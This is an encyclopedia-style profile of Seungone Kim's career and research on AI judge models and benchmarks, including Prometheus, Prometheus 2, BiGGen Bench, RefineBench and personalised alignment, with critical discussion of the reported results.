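# Seungone Kim: career and research on evaluating language models

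## Education, research posts, collaborators and awards

Seungone Kim is a PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University's Language Technologies Institute in Pittsburgh. Kim studies how to measure what AI systems do well and badly, and is best known for Prometheus, a family of openly available models that grade other models' answers. More recently, Kim has tested AI systems that review and write scientific papers.

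A language model is a system trained on text that produces text in answer to a prompt. A developer first trains the model on a very large body of general text. Further training, called post-training, then shapes how it answers, using either worked examples or a reward, which is a score that determines which answers the training makes more likely. Researchers compare the resulting models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. If every task has one right answer, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter, a short program can check the answers. An essay or a piece of advice has no single right answer. People can grade these, but doing so is slow and expensive, so researchers now use another language model, called the judge model, for much of the grading. The judge usually works from a rubric, a written list of criteria that often describes what earns each score.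 In direct assessment, the judge grades one answer by itself, typically on a scale of 1 to 5. In pairwise ranking, it picks the better of two answers to the same prompt.

Someone must then check the grader. If a judge model favours bad answers, the benchmark ranks the wrong model first, and a developer who uses the same scores as a reward trains the next model to give those bad answers. In 2024, *Prometheus 2*, by Kim, Suk and colleagues, reported that researchers often relied on GPT-4, a closed OpenAI model that raised concerns about transparency, control and price, while the scores of open alternatives diverged widely from those of human graders. Judges still need checking even though models have improved. In October 2026, Lee, Kim and colleagues used a judge model in *Into the Unknown* to grade 135 research papers written by AI agents, which are language models that work through many steps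 with tools such as a code terminal and web search. They had scientists verify the rubrics beforehand because they considered AI reviewers alone unreliable.

### From Yonsei to Carnegie Mellon

Kim studied in South Korea, first at Yonsei University and then at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), and interned at the research labs of two Korean companies, NAVER and LG. The dates below come from Kim's homepage and 2025 CV.

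| Dates | Post or degree | Advisers or mentors | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 to February 2023 | B.S., Yonsei University | | Computer science, in seven semesters |
| July 2022 to February 2023 | Research intern, KAIST | Joel Jang, in Minjoon Seo's group | Models trained on a single task |
| March 2023 to August 2024 | M.S., KAIST | Minjoon Seo | Judge models and step-by-step reasoning, in three semesters |
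| March to December 2023 | Research intern, NAVER AI Lab | Jamin Shin | Open judge models for text and images |
| January to June 2024 | Research intern, LG AI Research | Kyungjae Lee, Moontae Lee | A broad benchmark for generated text |
| Autumn 2024 onwards | PhD, Carnegie Mellon | Graham Neubig, Sean Welleck | Evaluation and AI for science |
| May to December 2025 | Research intern, FAIR (Meta's AI research lab) | Ilia Kulikov, Jason Weston | Synthetic data for better reasoning |

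In a March 2026 version of the homepage, Kim also announced a second stay at Meta from May to December 2026, with the project still to be decided. It is unclear whether the stay took place. *Into the Unknown*, from October, lists Carnegie Mellon as Kim's only affiliation, but that would be possible whether or not Kim was at Meta.

The people in the table recur as co-authors long after the posts ended. Seo, Shin, Jang, both Lees, Neubig and Welleck all co-authored BiGGen Bench, the benchmark Kim built at LG. Juyoung Suk and Guijin Son, whom Kim mentored when they were undergraduates, became regular collaborators, and Suk shares first authorship of Prometheus 2. Researchers from KAIST and from NEC Laboratories Europe, an industrial lab in Heidelberg, worked with the Carnegie Mellon group on Kim, Yoon and colleagues' *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026). Kim has also co-authored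 work with researchers at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, such as Bill Yuchen Lin on Prometheus 2, but lists no post there.

The Decoder, an AI news site, described the Prometheus 2 team as led by Kim, although Kim and Suk contributed equally. Kim's homepage lists 37 papers, 12 of them with Kim as first or joint first author. *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 paper on the shrinking supply of data for training AI, has 49 authors, including Kim. Since March, the computational linguistics conference ACL 2026 has accepted a paper on reasoning models as evaluators, according to NEC Laboratories Europe. Kim is its first-listed author, and the homepage still showed it as under review.

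### Early work: how to train small models

Kim worked on training language models before working on evaluating them. The usual training method in 2022 was instruction tuning, in which researchers took a model already trained on general text and trained it further on a few hundred tasks together, each phrased as written instructions. They hoped the model could then do tasks that were not in its training, and they generally believed that more tasks made a better model.

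Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested that belief in *Exploring the Benefits of Training Expert Language Models over Instruction Tuning*. Kim was the second of eight authors, and the paper appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The team's comparison model was T0-3B, an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Starting from the same kind of base model, T5, they trained 296 separate "experts", one for each instruction in a training collection that closely matched T0's. For each expert, they froze the base model and trained only an add-on of about 100 million parameters, on at most 50,000 examples.

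Seven of the 296 experts beat T0-3B in average accuracy over 11 datasets not used in training. The best expert, trained on a single instruction from Cosmos QA, a set of multiple-choice questions that require common sense, scored 54.63%, against 51.43% for T0-3B. That 3.20-point lead is probably somewhat inflated, because the team chose the best expert by its results on those same 11 datasets, and the top score among 296 will owe something to luck. The same expert led by only 1.29 points on a fairer test, 13 other tasks from the benchmark BIG-bench.

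In practice, one would have to choose the expert before knowing the scores. Jang and colleagues tried automating this choice by taking 32 examples of the new task, finding the stored training example most similar to each, and using the expert that came up most often. This method beat T0-3B by 2.05 points on the 11 datasets but fell 5.37 points behind on eight tasks that required written text. A perfect choice for every dataset would have gained 11.94 points on those 11 datasets. Most of the potential gain therefore depended on a selection step that the team left for later work. They also didn't compare their approach with instruction-tuned models above 11 billion parameters, which might be harmed less by learning many tasks at once.

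Kim's next training paper, *The CoT Collection* (Kim, Joo and colleagues, 2023), set out to teach small models chain-of-thought reasoning by example. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which helped models with more than 100 billion parameters but did little for small ones. Kim and Se June Joo contributed equally to the paper, which appeared at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing. Kim did the work as an intern at NAVER. Training data was scarce because earlier work had mostly relied on nine public datasets with written-out reasoning. The team selected 1,060 tasks from the Flan Collection, an existing set of instruction-tuning data, and used OpenAI's Codex model to write 1.84 million explanations. They gave Codex the correct answer with each question, so that it only had to explain the answer, and then filtered the results. They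 used this data to train Flan-T5, an already instruction-tuned model, in sizes of 3 and 11 billion parameters.

Kim and colleagues tested the models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 difficult datasets outside the training material. They reported gains of 4.34 points for the smaller model and 2.60 for the larger, but calculated them differently. The 4.34 is the smaller model's gain on step-by-step answers, from 34.06% to 38.40%, while the 2.60 is the larger model's average gain across step-by-step and direct answers. On step-by-step answers alone, the larger model gained 3.63 points, from 38.57% to 42.20%. The smaller model's average gain across both types was 1.69 points, because its direct answers became slightly worse.

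Training on 10,000 explanations spread over all 1,060 tasks gave better results than training on 180,000 explanations from the nine older datasets, so variety of tasks mattered more than the number of explanations. This is compatible with the expert paper, in which a model trained on one task could beat a model trained on hundreds, because 289 of the 296 experts had failed to beat T0-3B. Training on many tasks is therefore safer for anyone who cannot tell in advance which single task will work.

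*The CoT Collection* reports that, after further training on 64 examples from each of four legal and medical datasets, Kim's 11-billion-parameter model averaged 68.96%, 13.98 points above ChatGPT with examples in its prompt. This comparison deserves some caution because the documents were long and ChatGPT could then process only about 4,000 tokens (word pieces), so the 64 examples did not all fit. On 23 of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, GPT-4 averaged 67.40% and Kim's model 48.00%.

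Both papers are now dated, because they deal with models that answered short questions, whereas the agents in *Into the Unknown* worked for about 14 hours on an average submission. Two of their features help explain what Kim did next. Almost all the scores came from comparing an answer with a key or a reference text, which is of little use for long, open-ended answers. Also, nobody could repeat the data generation exactly after OpenAI withdrew Codex in 2023, and Kim and colleagues called this dependence on closed models "extremely concerning". Later that year, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) introduced an open model for grading in *Prometheus*, with support from a joint KAIST and NAVER research centre.

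### Awards

Kim's most important award is the Best Paper Award for BiGGen Bench at NAACL 2025, the main computational linguistics conference of the Americas. In BiGGen Bench, judge models grade open-ended answers across a wide range of abilities. Kim is the first of the paper's 32 authors. NAACL's *Best papers* (2025) confirms the award and describes the selection as blind. LG (2025) reported more than 1,400 accepted papers and credited Kim with the work, done as an intern in its lab.

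Two other papers won recognition at workshops of NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference. FLASK, a method that grades each skill in an answer separately, received an honorable mention at the 2023 workshop on instruction tuning and is listed among the workshop's talks in NeurIPS's *Oral Presentations* (2023). Seonghyeon Ye was the first author and Kim the fifth of nine. RefineBench, which tests whether models can improve their own answers, was the runner-up for best paper at a 2025 workshop on multi-turn conversations. Kim shares first authorship with Young-Jun Lee, who went on to lead *Into the Unknown*. According to the team's project page for *RefineBench* (2025), its talk was in the top 1% of the workshop. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) later published the paper at ICLR, another machine learning conference.

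In October 2024, Kim received the NEC Student Research Fellowship, which funds future research on synthetic data, or text that models generate for training other models. Kiril Gashteovski and Carolin Lawrence of NEC's European laboratories have written several papers with Kim, and the company also made a gift towards *Into the Unknown*.

### Research aim and public positions

Kim now describes the focus of the research as "LLM Evaluation and AI for Science" (LLM stands for large language model). Kim aims to build benchmarks that "systematically identify weaknesses in LLMs and AI scientist agents", and to develop ways of generating data, post-training models and running them that can solve the hardest problems in science and engineering. In 2024, shortly before starting the PhD, Kim spoke more broadly of "establishing a science of language model behaviors". That plan already included looking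 for specific weaknesses, but the focus on testing models in scientific research came later.

Kim also lists "Reward Model Overoptimization" and "Personalized Alignment" as interests on a June 2026 profile at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Overoptimization occurs when training raises a model's score from an automatic grader while the quality of its answers stalls or falls. It is a familiar problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and is the closest link between that field and Kim's work on judges. Personalized alignment means fitting a model's answers to individual users' preferences.

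Kim gave ten invited talks between June 2023 and April 2025, mostly to company research groups. One was part of a seminar on model-based evaluation at the Korean firm SKT. Kim's public positions on alignment, AI risk and governance are those argued in the papers.

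## Judge models tested against human graders

In 2023, researchers usually used GPT-4 to grade long, open-ended answers. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE mostly count the words an answer shares with a reference text, so they can give a good answer a low score if it uses different words. GPT-4 could follow a written rubric, and its scores were much closer to those of human graders. But Kim and colleagues thought a closed model was a poor foundation for research because OpenAI could update it at any time, so nobody could be sure of reproducing an earlier result. They also estimated that grading 16 models on 1,000 test items could cost more than $2,000.

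### Prometheus and the Feedback Collection

Their alternative was Prometheus, an open model they trained only to grade. Kim and ten co-authors presented the paper at ICLR in May 2024. Kim, Jamin Shin and Yejin Cho contributed equally.

To train such a model, the team needed examples of graded answers, and they had GPT-4 write nearly all of them. They first wrote 50 rubrics, each describing the five scores for a single quality. They then showed GPT-4 four rubrics at a time and asked for a new one, repeating and paraphrasing until they had 1,000. GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions for each rubric, 20,000 in all. For each instruction, it wrote five answers, one for each score, with feedback justifying the score, plus a second top-scoring answer as a reference. The resulting dataset, the Feedback Collection, holds 100,000 graded answers, with 20,000 at each score so that a model trained on it would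 not learn to favour one score.

The team asked GPT-4 to write an answer that deserved a given score, such as two points, and then used that score as the answer's grade. Prometheus therefore learned what GPT-4 produces as a two-point answer, and only a test against human graders can show whether people would give that answer the same score.

The team trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-Chat, an open model from Meta. The trained judge receives the instruction, the answer to grade, the rubric and the reference answer. It writes feedback, then a whole-number score from 1 to 5. The rubric can be narrow, such as whether a reply is formal enough to send to one's boss.

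To compare Prometheus with people, Kim and colleagues took 45 answers, each with its own rubric, from three test sets. One was Feedback Bench, which they had built in the same way as the training data, and the others were two public sets of chat prompts, Vicuna Bench and MT Bench. Crowd workers scored the answers. The team measured agreement by the Pearson correlation, which for human scores h and model scores m is

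r = Σ(h − H)(m − M) / √(Σ(h − H)² × Σ(m − M)²)

where H and M are the average human and model scores. It is 1 when the two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion, and about 0 when they are unrelated. The larger Prometheus reached 0.897, GPT-4 0.882 and ChatGPT 0.392.

This puts Prometheus level with GPT-4 but not ahead of it. Because the comparison used only 45 answers, the 95% interval around 0.897 runs from roughly 0.82 to 0.94, which easily includes GPT-4's figure. The team also left out coding and maths questions, where they acknowledged GPT-4 was still hard to beat.

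A high correlation can also hide a consistent error. Suppose a person gives five answers 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge model gives them 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. The two sets of scores rise and fall by the same amounts, so r is exactly 1, even though the judge scores every answer one point lower than the person does. If an answer needs a 4 to pass, the person passes two and the judge passes one. Scoring low doesn't affect a ranking of models if it applies equally to all of them, but it matters a great deal when deciding whether an answer is good enough.

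Prometheus may well have been harsh. The crowd workers preferred its written feedback to GPT-4's about 59% of the time, but when they rejected it, they did so mainly because it was too critical. The correlation of 0.897 doesn't measure whether its scores were also too low.

The team also compared Prometheus's scores with GPT-4's on a much larger number of answers. On the part of Feedback Bench with new rubrics, the larger Prometheus model's scores had a correlation of 0.860 with GPT-4's. On Vicuna Bench, MT Bench and the prompts from FLASK, the correlations fell to 0.466, 0.473 and 0.467, while GPT-4 correlated with its own repeated scores at 0.835 to 0.952. Kim and colleagues suspected that the prompts caused the drop, since those in the training data were long and detailed and those in the other benchmarks were short.

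The judge depended heavily on the reference answer. When the team left it out of the smaller model's training, the correlation on new rubrics fell from 0.847 to 0.626. Leaving out the feedback or the rubric lowered it less, to 0.673 and 0.745 respectively. The team's explanation is that a judge given a good answer does not have to solve the task itself. This approach does require someone to supply that answer.

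### Prometheus 2 and weight merging

Prometheus graded one answer at a time and could not directly compare two. To choose between two answers, the team had it grade each separately and, if the scores tied, grade them again until one scored higher. Kim and colleagues designed Prometheus 2 to both score single answers (direct assessment) and pick the better of two (pairwise ranking). They presented the paper at EMNLP in November 2024.

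The team built the new training data from the old by pairing the five answers to each instruction in every possible way, which gave ten pairs per instruction and 200,000 in all. The answer with the higher score in each pair was labelled the better one, and GPT-4 then wrote feedback on what the two answers had in common and where they differed. The preferences in the resulting dataset, called the Preference Collection, therefore come from GPT-4's scores rather than from people. Five annotators checked a sample of 200 pairs and found that the feedback was consistent with the label in 99.5% of them.

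The obvious next step, training one model on both collections together, worked poorly. Kim and colleagues instead trained two copies of the same base model, one on each collection, and averaged their parameters, also called weights. Because both copies start from the same model, each weight in one has a counterpart in the other, and the merged model takes

merged weight = α × direct assessment weight + (1 − α) × pairwise ranking weight

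With α at 0.5, this is a plain average. The team chose a variant called DARE-Linear, which first discards a random portion of the changes from training and scales up the rest. In their tests of the smaller model, it did barely better than plain averaging.

The larger model was Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral. After merging, its scores had an average correlation of 0.670 with GPT-4's on three direct assessment benchmarks, against 0.595 for joint training and 0.625 for training on direct assessment alone. In pairwise ranking, it agreed with people on 79.2% of pairs, compared with 75.3% for joint training and 75.4% for training on pairs alone. Merging two judges trained on the same format did not help, which suggests that the gain did not come simply from averaging out two models' errors. Kim and colleagues could not fully explain why merging across formats helped.

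They tested the models on four direct assessment benchmarks and four pairwise benchmarks. In the table, the direct assessment figures are correlations. The pairwise figures are the share of pairs, excluding ties, in which the judge picked the preferred answer. "Mixtral" is the base model before any training as a judge, and Claude 3 Opus is a closed model from Anthropic.

| Benchmark | Format | Compared with | Mixtral | Prometheus 2 (larger) | GPT-4 |
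|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna Bench | Direct | Claude 3 Opus | 0.579 | 0.635 | 0.694 |
| MT Bench | Direct | Claude 3 Opus | 0.539 | 0.614 | 0.717 |
| FLASK | Direct | People | 0.420 | 0.555 | 0.679 |
| Feedback Bench | Direct | GPT-4 | 0.673 | 0.898 | 0.753 |
| HHH Alignment | Pairwise | People | 77.4% | 85.5% | 91.0% |
| MT Bench Human Judgment | Pairwise | People | 71.4% | 72.0% | 79.9% |
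| Auto-J Eval | Pairwise | People | 73.5% | 80.0% | 83.1% |
| Preference Bench | Pairwise | GPT-4 | 84.0% | 90.7% | 85.5% |

Prometheus 2 was the best open judge in these tests, but it beat GPT-4 only on Feedback Bench and Preference Bench, which the team had built in the same way as the training data. On MT Bench Human Judgment, the extra training raised Mixtral's score by only half a point.

Among the direct assessment benchmarks used to test Prometheus 2, only FLASK has human scores. Kim and colleagues wrote that Prometheus 2 halved the gap between GPT-4 and the best earlier open judge in correlation with those scores. They took that judge to be the first Prometheus, at 0.449, but Auto-J, another open judge, scored 0.473 in their results, so the gap shrank by about 40%. Prometheus 2 also still relied on the reference answer. Without one, its correlation with the human scores fell from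 0.555 to 0.411, while GPT-4's fell from 0.679 to 0.616.

Other work extended the method to images and to languages other than English. In *Prometheus-Vision* (2024), Seongyun Lee, Kim and three co-authors used 15,000 detailed criteria to train a judge for answers about images. *M-Prometheus* (2025) adapted the Prometheus 2 recipe to train open judges for many languages, using data that was multilingual from the start.

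### Tests by other researchers

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) doubted that open judges could replace GPT-4 in general. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, they tested four, including the first Prometheus, on one another's test sets. On its own test set, Prometheus's scores correlated at about 0.87 with the scores in the data, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4. On pairs of answers from the test set of a rival judge, JudgeLM, Prometheus chose correctly only 24.6% of the time, or 54.2% when it graded the two answers separately, compared with 84.2% for GPT-4. This failure is not very damaging, since Prometheus had not been trained on pairs and Prometheus 2 later was.

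LLMBar is a set of answer pairs meant to expose bias in judges. Its adversarial pairs set a correct answer beside a wrong one that is more fluent, longer or otherwise superficially more impressive. Across four groups of these pairs, the smaller Prometheus picked the correct answer between 17% and 33% of the time, and GPT-4 between 64% and 77%. Random guessing would score 50%, so Prometheus was favouring the more impressive answer over the correct one. Telling Prometheus to look for accuracy didn't help on a test of factual accuracy in question answering. It scored 47.9% with a prompt about accuracy and 48.9% with its usual prompt, while GPT-4 scored 72.5%.

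Huang and colleagues concluded that narrow training turns a general model into a classifier for one task, which no longer really follows instructions. To support this, they trained DeBERTa, a much older kind of model about a twentieth of the size, on the Prometheus data. It reached correlations of 0.81 to 0.84 on the Prometheus test set, so a model can evidently do well on that test without much understanding.

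Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested Prometheus 2 on harder material in *JudgeBench*. They had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, answer difficult questions in general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding several times, and kept 350 pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong. Because the same model wrote both answers, a judge could not rely on differences in style. Each judge compared every pair twice, with the order swapped, and got no credit for a pair if its two verdicts conflicted. The smaller version of Prometheus 2 scored 34.9% and the larger 40.3%. GPT-4o scored 56.6%, and o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, scored 80.9% at its highest setting.

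Prometheus 2 showed some skill as a judge, though not much. Tan and colleagues treated 50% as the level of random guessing, but a judge that guessed at random each time would be right in both orders on only a quarter of the pairs. Training a model as a judge sometimes helped. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 40.9% to 53.4% after the company Skywork trained it to judge. But models scored about as well at judging as they did at answering the questions themselves. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions, almost the same as its score as a judge.

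### Reasoning models as judges

If judging a hard answer requires being able to solve the problem, a better problem-solver should be a better judge, even without training in judging. Kim, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Process Evaluators*. *Findings of ACL 2026*, a companion volume to the ACL conference, published the paper in July 2026 without the word "Process" in its title. Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, in which they check and correct their own work.

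Their method splits an answer into steps and asks the reasoning model about one step at a time, with the earlier steps in view. The model reasons about the step and then writes 1 if it is correct or 0 if it is not. The team turned this verdict into a score between 0 and 1:

s = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Here a and b are the model's raw values for writing 1 and 0, so s is high when the model strongly favours 1. They could also ask for a verdict on the whole answer, score it the same way, and average that score with the combined score for the steps.

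They first tried the step checks on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions to maths problems in which people had marked the first wrong step. Its measure, F1, penalises missed errors, false alarms and errors found in the wrong place. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, scored 75.5 when it read each solution in one go. Checking every step separately raised this to 78.6, and a majority vote over eight checks per step raised it to 82.8. The previous best open specialist, a 72-billion-parameter model trained on labelled steps, had scored 78.3. Voting took much more computation, with about 60 checks for an average solution of 7.56 steps. OpenAI's closed o1-mini scored 87.9 without checking each step separately.

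In a second experiment, Kim, Wu and colleagues used judges to pick the best of several candidate answers, mostly to maths, science and coding questions. With only one candidate, 38.2% of answers were correct. With eight candidates, the larger Prometheus 2 raised this to 41.9%, and the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, judging both the steps and the whole answer, raised it to 52.0%. With 64 candidates, Prometheus 2's result fell to 40.8%, an example of overoptimization through selection instead of training.

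The 72-billion-parameter specialist reached 50.6% with 64 candidates, using roughly as much computation as the reasoning judge with eight. The reasoning judge's 1.4-point lead is uncertain, because the team's repeat of the eight-candidate experiment gave a 96% interval of about four points either way. Its lead over Prometheus 2 is far larger, and little of that lead came from checking steps separately, since the same reasoning model got 51.1% by judging only whole answers and 50.3% by judging only steps. Kim and colleagues took this as a hint that a judge's problem-solving ability matters more than its training in judging, which comes close to conceding the critics' point about Prometheus.

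It does not show how best to grade essays or advice, which Kim's team built Prometheus to judge, because nearly all the questions had answers that a program could check. An extra test in law, economics and engineering used multiple-choice questions. Specialised training may also still help when the model being trained can reason. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to reason at length about each step. It beat a judge that worked from a prompt alone by 7.2% on part of ProcessBench when both had the same amount of text to reason in.

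### Judging in 2026

The Prometheus scores are out of date, since both the judges and the models they graded are several generations old. Two legal benchmarks from 2026 still use rubrics, but their judges are the strongest general models available rather than specially trained ones.

*PLawBench* (2026) chose its judge with a test much like Kim's from 2023. Three legal experts graded answers to at least a tenth of the questions in each area, and of three candidate judges, Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed with them most closely. The test again measured agreement by correlation, so it had the same weakness. The benchmark scores each model by the share of available points it earns, so a judge that was consistently too strict would lower every score and still correlate just as well with the experts.

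*Magis-Bench* (2026) used four judge models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to grade 23 models on 74 questions from Brazilian examinations for judges, following the official rubrics. The four produced almost the same ranking, with a Kendall's W of 0.984, where 1 means identical rankings. A human examiner might still have disagreed with them, because the four could share the same bias. They did pass one check by giving nearly full marks to answers written with access to the rubric.

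Grading one model with one judge cost between $4.43 and $5.91, so Kim's 2023 complaint about cost is now much weaker. Kim's complaint about control still applies, because all four judges in *Magis-Bench* are closed models and the one in *PLawBench* is a preview version, which Google can change or withdraw.

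## Benchmarks and training runs in which a model gives the score

A benchmark that compares a hundred models on hundreds of questions needs tens of thousands of grades, and a training run needs far more. Nobody can check them all, so the judge model's errors affect the results. Random errors mostly cancel out when a benchmark averages over many answers, but consistent errors do not. If a judge gives long answers half a point too much, a wordy model gains half a point without being any better. Much of Kim's work on benchmarks tries to reduce such errors by telling the judge exactly what to look for.

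### From twelve skills to a rubric for every question

In 2023, a judge model usually gave an answer one overall grade. *FLASK* (Ye et al., 2023) split that grade into 12 skills, such as logical correctness, factuality and conciseness. Its 1,740 questions came from 122 existing datasets, and GPT-4 picked the three skills that mattered most for each question. The judge then scored the answer from 1 to 5 on each of the three, using a rubric for the skill and a reference answer.

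Ten people graded four models' answers to 200 of the questions. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.732 with the human scores when it graded each skill separately, and 0.673 when it gave a single grade. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, grading by skill did not improve this correlation (0.449 against 0.450), though it did improve a measure based on rank order. In the separate skill scores, open models trained on GPT-3.5's answers nearly matched it in readability and conciseness but were far behind in logic and factual knowledge, a difference that a single grade would have hidden.

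Ye and colleagues wrote separate criteria for each of the 89 hardest questions. They then had GPT-3.5 lengthen its answers without changing the content, and counted how often the judge's score stayed the same. This happened most often with the question's own criteria and least often with a single overall grade. Writing these criteria took extra manual work, so the team did not write them for the other questions.

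*The BiGGen Bench* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2025) gives every question its own rubric. It has 765 questions in 77 tasks, covering nine capabilities. One question asks how two characters, Emma and Max, will behave, and the judge checks whether the answer predicts that Emma will talk Max out of breaking a castle by reminding him of past experience. A judge grading for general helpfulness would have to infer this criterion.

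Eighteen co-authors wrote the first questions, and ten native speakers wrote others in ten languages. Kim reviewed them and dropped 23 tasks, which left 385 questions. The team then used GPT-4 to double that number, with the human-written questions as examples, so about half of the final questions began as GPT-4's text. Each co-author checked questions that others had written, and the team revised or removed the weak ones.

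The team tested 103 models, of which 28 had no post-training, 61 were open models with post-training, and 14 were closed. The five judges were two versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Prometheus 2, and a version of Prometheus 2 with further training on GPT-4's feedback. To check the judges, people graded 3,236 of the answers. Averaged over the nine capabilities, the correlation with the human grades was 0.623 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.578 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.471 for Prometheus 2, and 0.577 for the version with further training. A majority vote of all five judges reached 0.627, barely more than GPT-4 Turbo alone, so the judges may often have been wrong about the same answers.

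A correlation of 0.623 means that GPT-4 Turbo's scores account for roughly two-fifths of the variation in the human scores. Some of the remaining variation is ordinary disagreement between people. A single grade from GPT-4 Turbo is not very reliable. Averaging a model's grades over hundreds of questions gives a much more reliable result, provided the judge's errors do not favour some models over others.

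The table shows how well GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people on each capability and how far the closed models led the open ones. The lead is measured in standard deviations (Hedges's g).

| Capability | Example of a task | Correlation with people | Lead of closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Working from a false context | 0.718 | 0.49 |
| Reasoning | Proofs in mathematics | 0.695 | 0.65 |
| Safety | Keeping a secret | 0.692 | 0.36 |
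| Planning | Planning a trip | 0.678 | 0.58 |
| Instruction following | Writing educational material | 0.647 | 0.38 |
| Refinement | Revising an essay | 0.578 | 0.46 |
| Multilingual ability | Writing a poem | 0.574 | 0.84 |
| Tool use | Browsing the web | 0.551 | 0.58 |
| Theory of mind | Guessing an emotion | 0.478 | 0.59 |

Open models were closest to proprietary ones in safety and instruction following, and furthest behind in languages other than English, followed by reasoning. The gap in languages is less certain than the gap in reasoning because the judge model agreed less with people on tasks in those languages. Size explained 47% of the variation in scores among models without post-training but only 22% among open models with it, which suggests that the quality of post-training mattered a good deal. These results describe models from early 2024 and are weak evidence about current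 ones.

The method of writing a rubric for each question has lasted better than the rankings. When Kim and colleagues gave the same judges three kinds of criteria, the question's own rubric produced the closest agreement with people. With those rubrics, the retrained Prometheus 2 agreed with people more closely than GPT-4 Turbo did with general criteria. If the human graders used the same rubrics, some of that gain came from the shared instructions, since two graders with the same instructions tend to agree. FLASK's skill rubrics did worse than general criteria, contrary to the earlier paper's findings. Kim's team suspected that this was because FLASK had matched its questions to its 12 skills, whereas the BiGGen Bench questions were written before the skills were applied to them.

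The team also checked for a bias towards long answers and found a correlation of only 0.05 between length and score. This is reassuring but indirect evidence, because long, low-scoring answers from weak models could offset a bias towards longer answers from better ones. FLASK tested for the bias more directly by lengthening the same answer and grading it again.

### Can models correct their own answers?

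*RefineBench* replaced the five-point scale with a checklist of yes-or-no items. It has 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities, with about ten items for each problem. A model answers each problem and can then revise its answer up to four times. It passes a problem only if the judge, GPT-4.1, answers yes to every item.

The 34 models barely improved when they had to find their own mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, went from 29.5% to 31.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 8.1% to 7.9%. The models could mostly correct their answers once they knew what was wanted. When the prompt listed the items an answer had failed, Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 98.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% when it could see the whole checklist but not which items it had failed.

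Some of the checklist items the models failed may have reflected the marker's expectations rather than mistakes in the answers. Experts reviewed 854 items from 100 of the problems and found 96.1% appropriate, which leaves 33 doubtful ones. Up to a third of those problems could therefore have had a doubtful item, and failing one item fails the whole answer. The near-perfect score with feedback is also less impressive than it looks, because the feedback came from the marking scheme.

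### Training a model to answer as its user wants

In two papers co-authored by Kim, the model that writes the answer gets the kind of information that a judge gets from a rubric. In the usual post-training method, people choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. This method assumes that "better" means much the same to everyone, but one person may want a short answer and another a full one. Both papers therefore replace a general notion of helpfulness with criteria the user states, as BiGGen Bench replaced it with criteria for each question.

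Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, trained a separate model for each of six preferences. Kim was the second of nine authors. The preferences formed three pairs of opposites: simple enough for a schoolchild or fit only for a PhD student, concise or exhaustive, and friendly or unfriendly. Tulu, an open model, wrote pairs of answers to 10,000 prompts, and GPT-4 chose the answer in each pair that better fitted a given preference. The team used these choices to train reward models, and then six versions of a smaller Tulu with 7 billion parameters. A user picks one preference from each pair, and the system merges the three matching models by taking a weighted average of their parameters, as Kim's team later did for Prometheus 2. Merging means that the team needs to train only one model per preference, rather than one per combination. Ten pairs of opposites would need 20 models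 but allow 1,024 combinations.

The main alternative was a single model trained on all eight combinations, with the user's choice written in the prompt. Jang and colleagues compared the two approaches on 50 prompts for each combination. GPT-4 favoured the merged models in 53.0% of the comparisons that were not ties, but crowd workers favoured them in only 43.8%, so relying on GPT-4 alone would have meant picking the wrong winner. Both GPT-4 and the crowd workers preferred the merged models to a model trained in the ordinary way on general preferences, by about 55% to 45%. When the team added two more preferences, for sassy and sarcastic answers, they had to train only two new models, whereas the single model had to be retrained. GPT-4, the only judge in this test, favoured the merged models in 59.1% of comparisons.

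Keeping a model for every preference is still cumbersome. In *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) trained one model to follow any preference stated in its system message, the instructions on how to behave that a model receives before the user's prompt. Kim was the third of four authors. The team took about 66,000 prompts from existing datasets. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo generated three sets of user values, covering style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. It then turned each set into a system message and wrote a matching answer. The team trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on the resulting 197,000 examples and named the trained model Janus.

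They tested Janus on 921 combinations of a prompt and a new system message, each with its own rubric. Human graders found Janus at least as good as Mistral's post-trained version in 75.2% of comparisons, and at least as good as GPT-4 in 66.4%. GPT-4 Turbo gave Janus an average score of 4.17 out of 5, against 3.93 for Mistral's version and 4.10 for GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo had also written the answers that Janus learned from, so the human comparisons are better evidence. Janus wrote longer answers than the models it beat, which may have helped it with both the human graders and GPT-4 Turbo.

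The same base model scored 3.88 after training on generally helpful answers, 4.01 after training on the personalised answers without their system messages, and 4.17 with them. Over half of the gain therefore came from including the system messages, which describe the values each answer was meant to serve.

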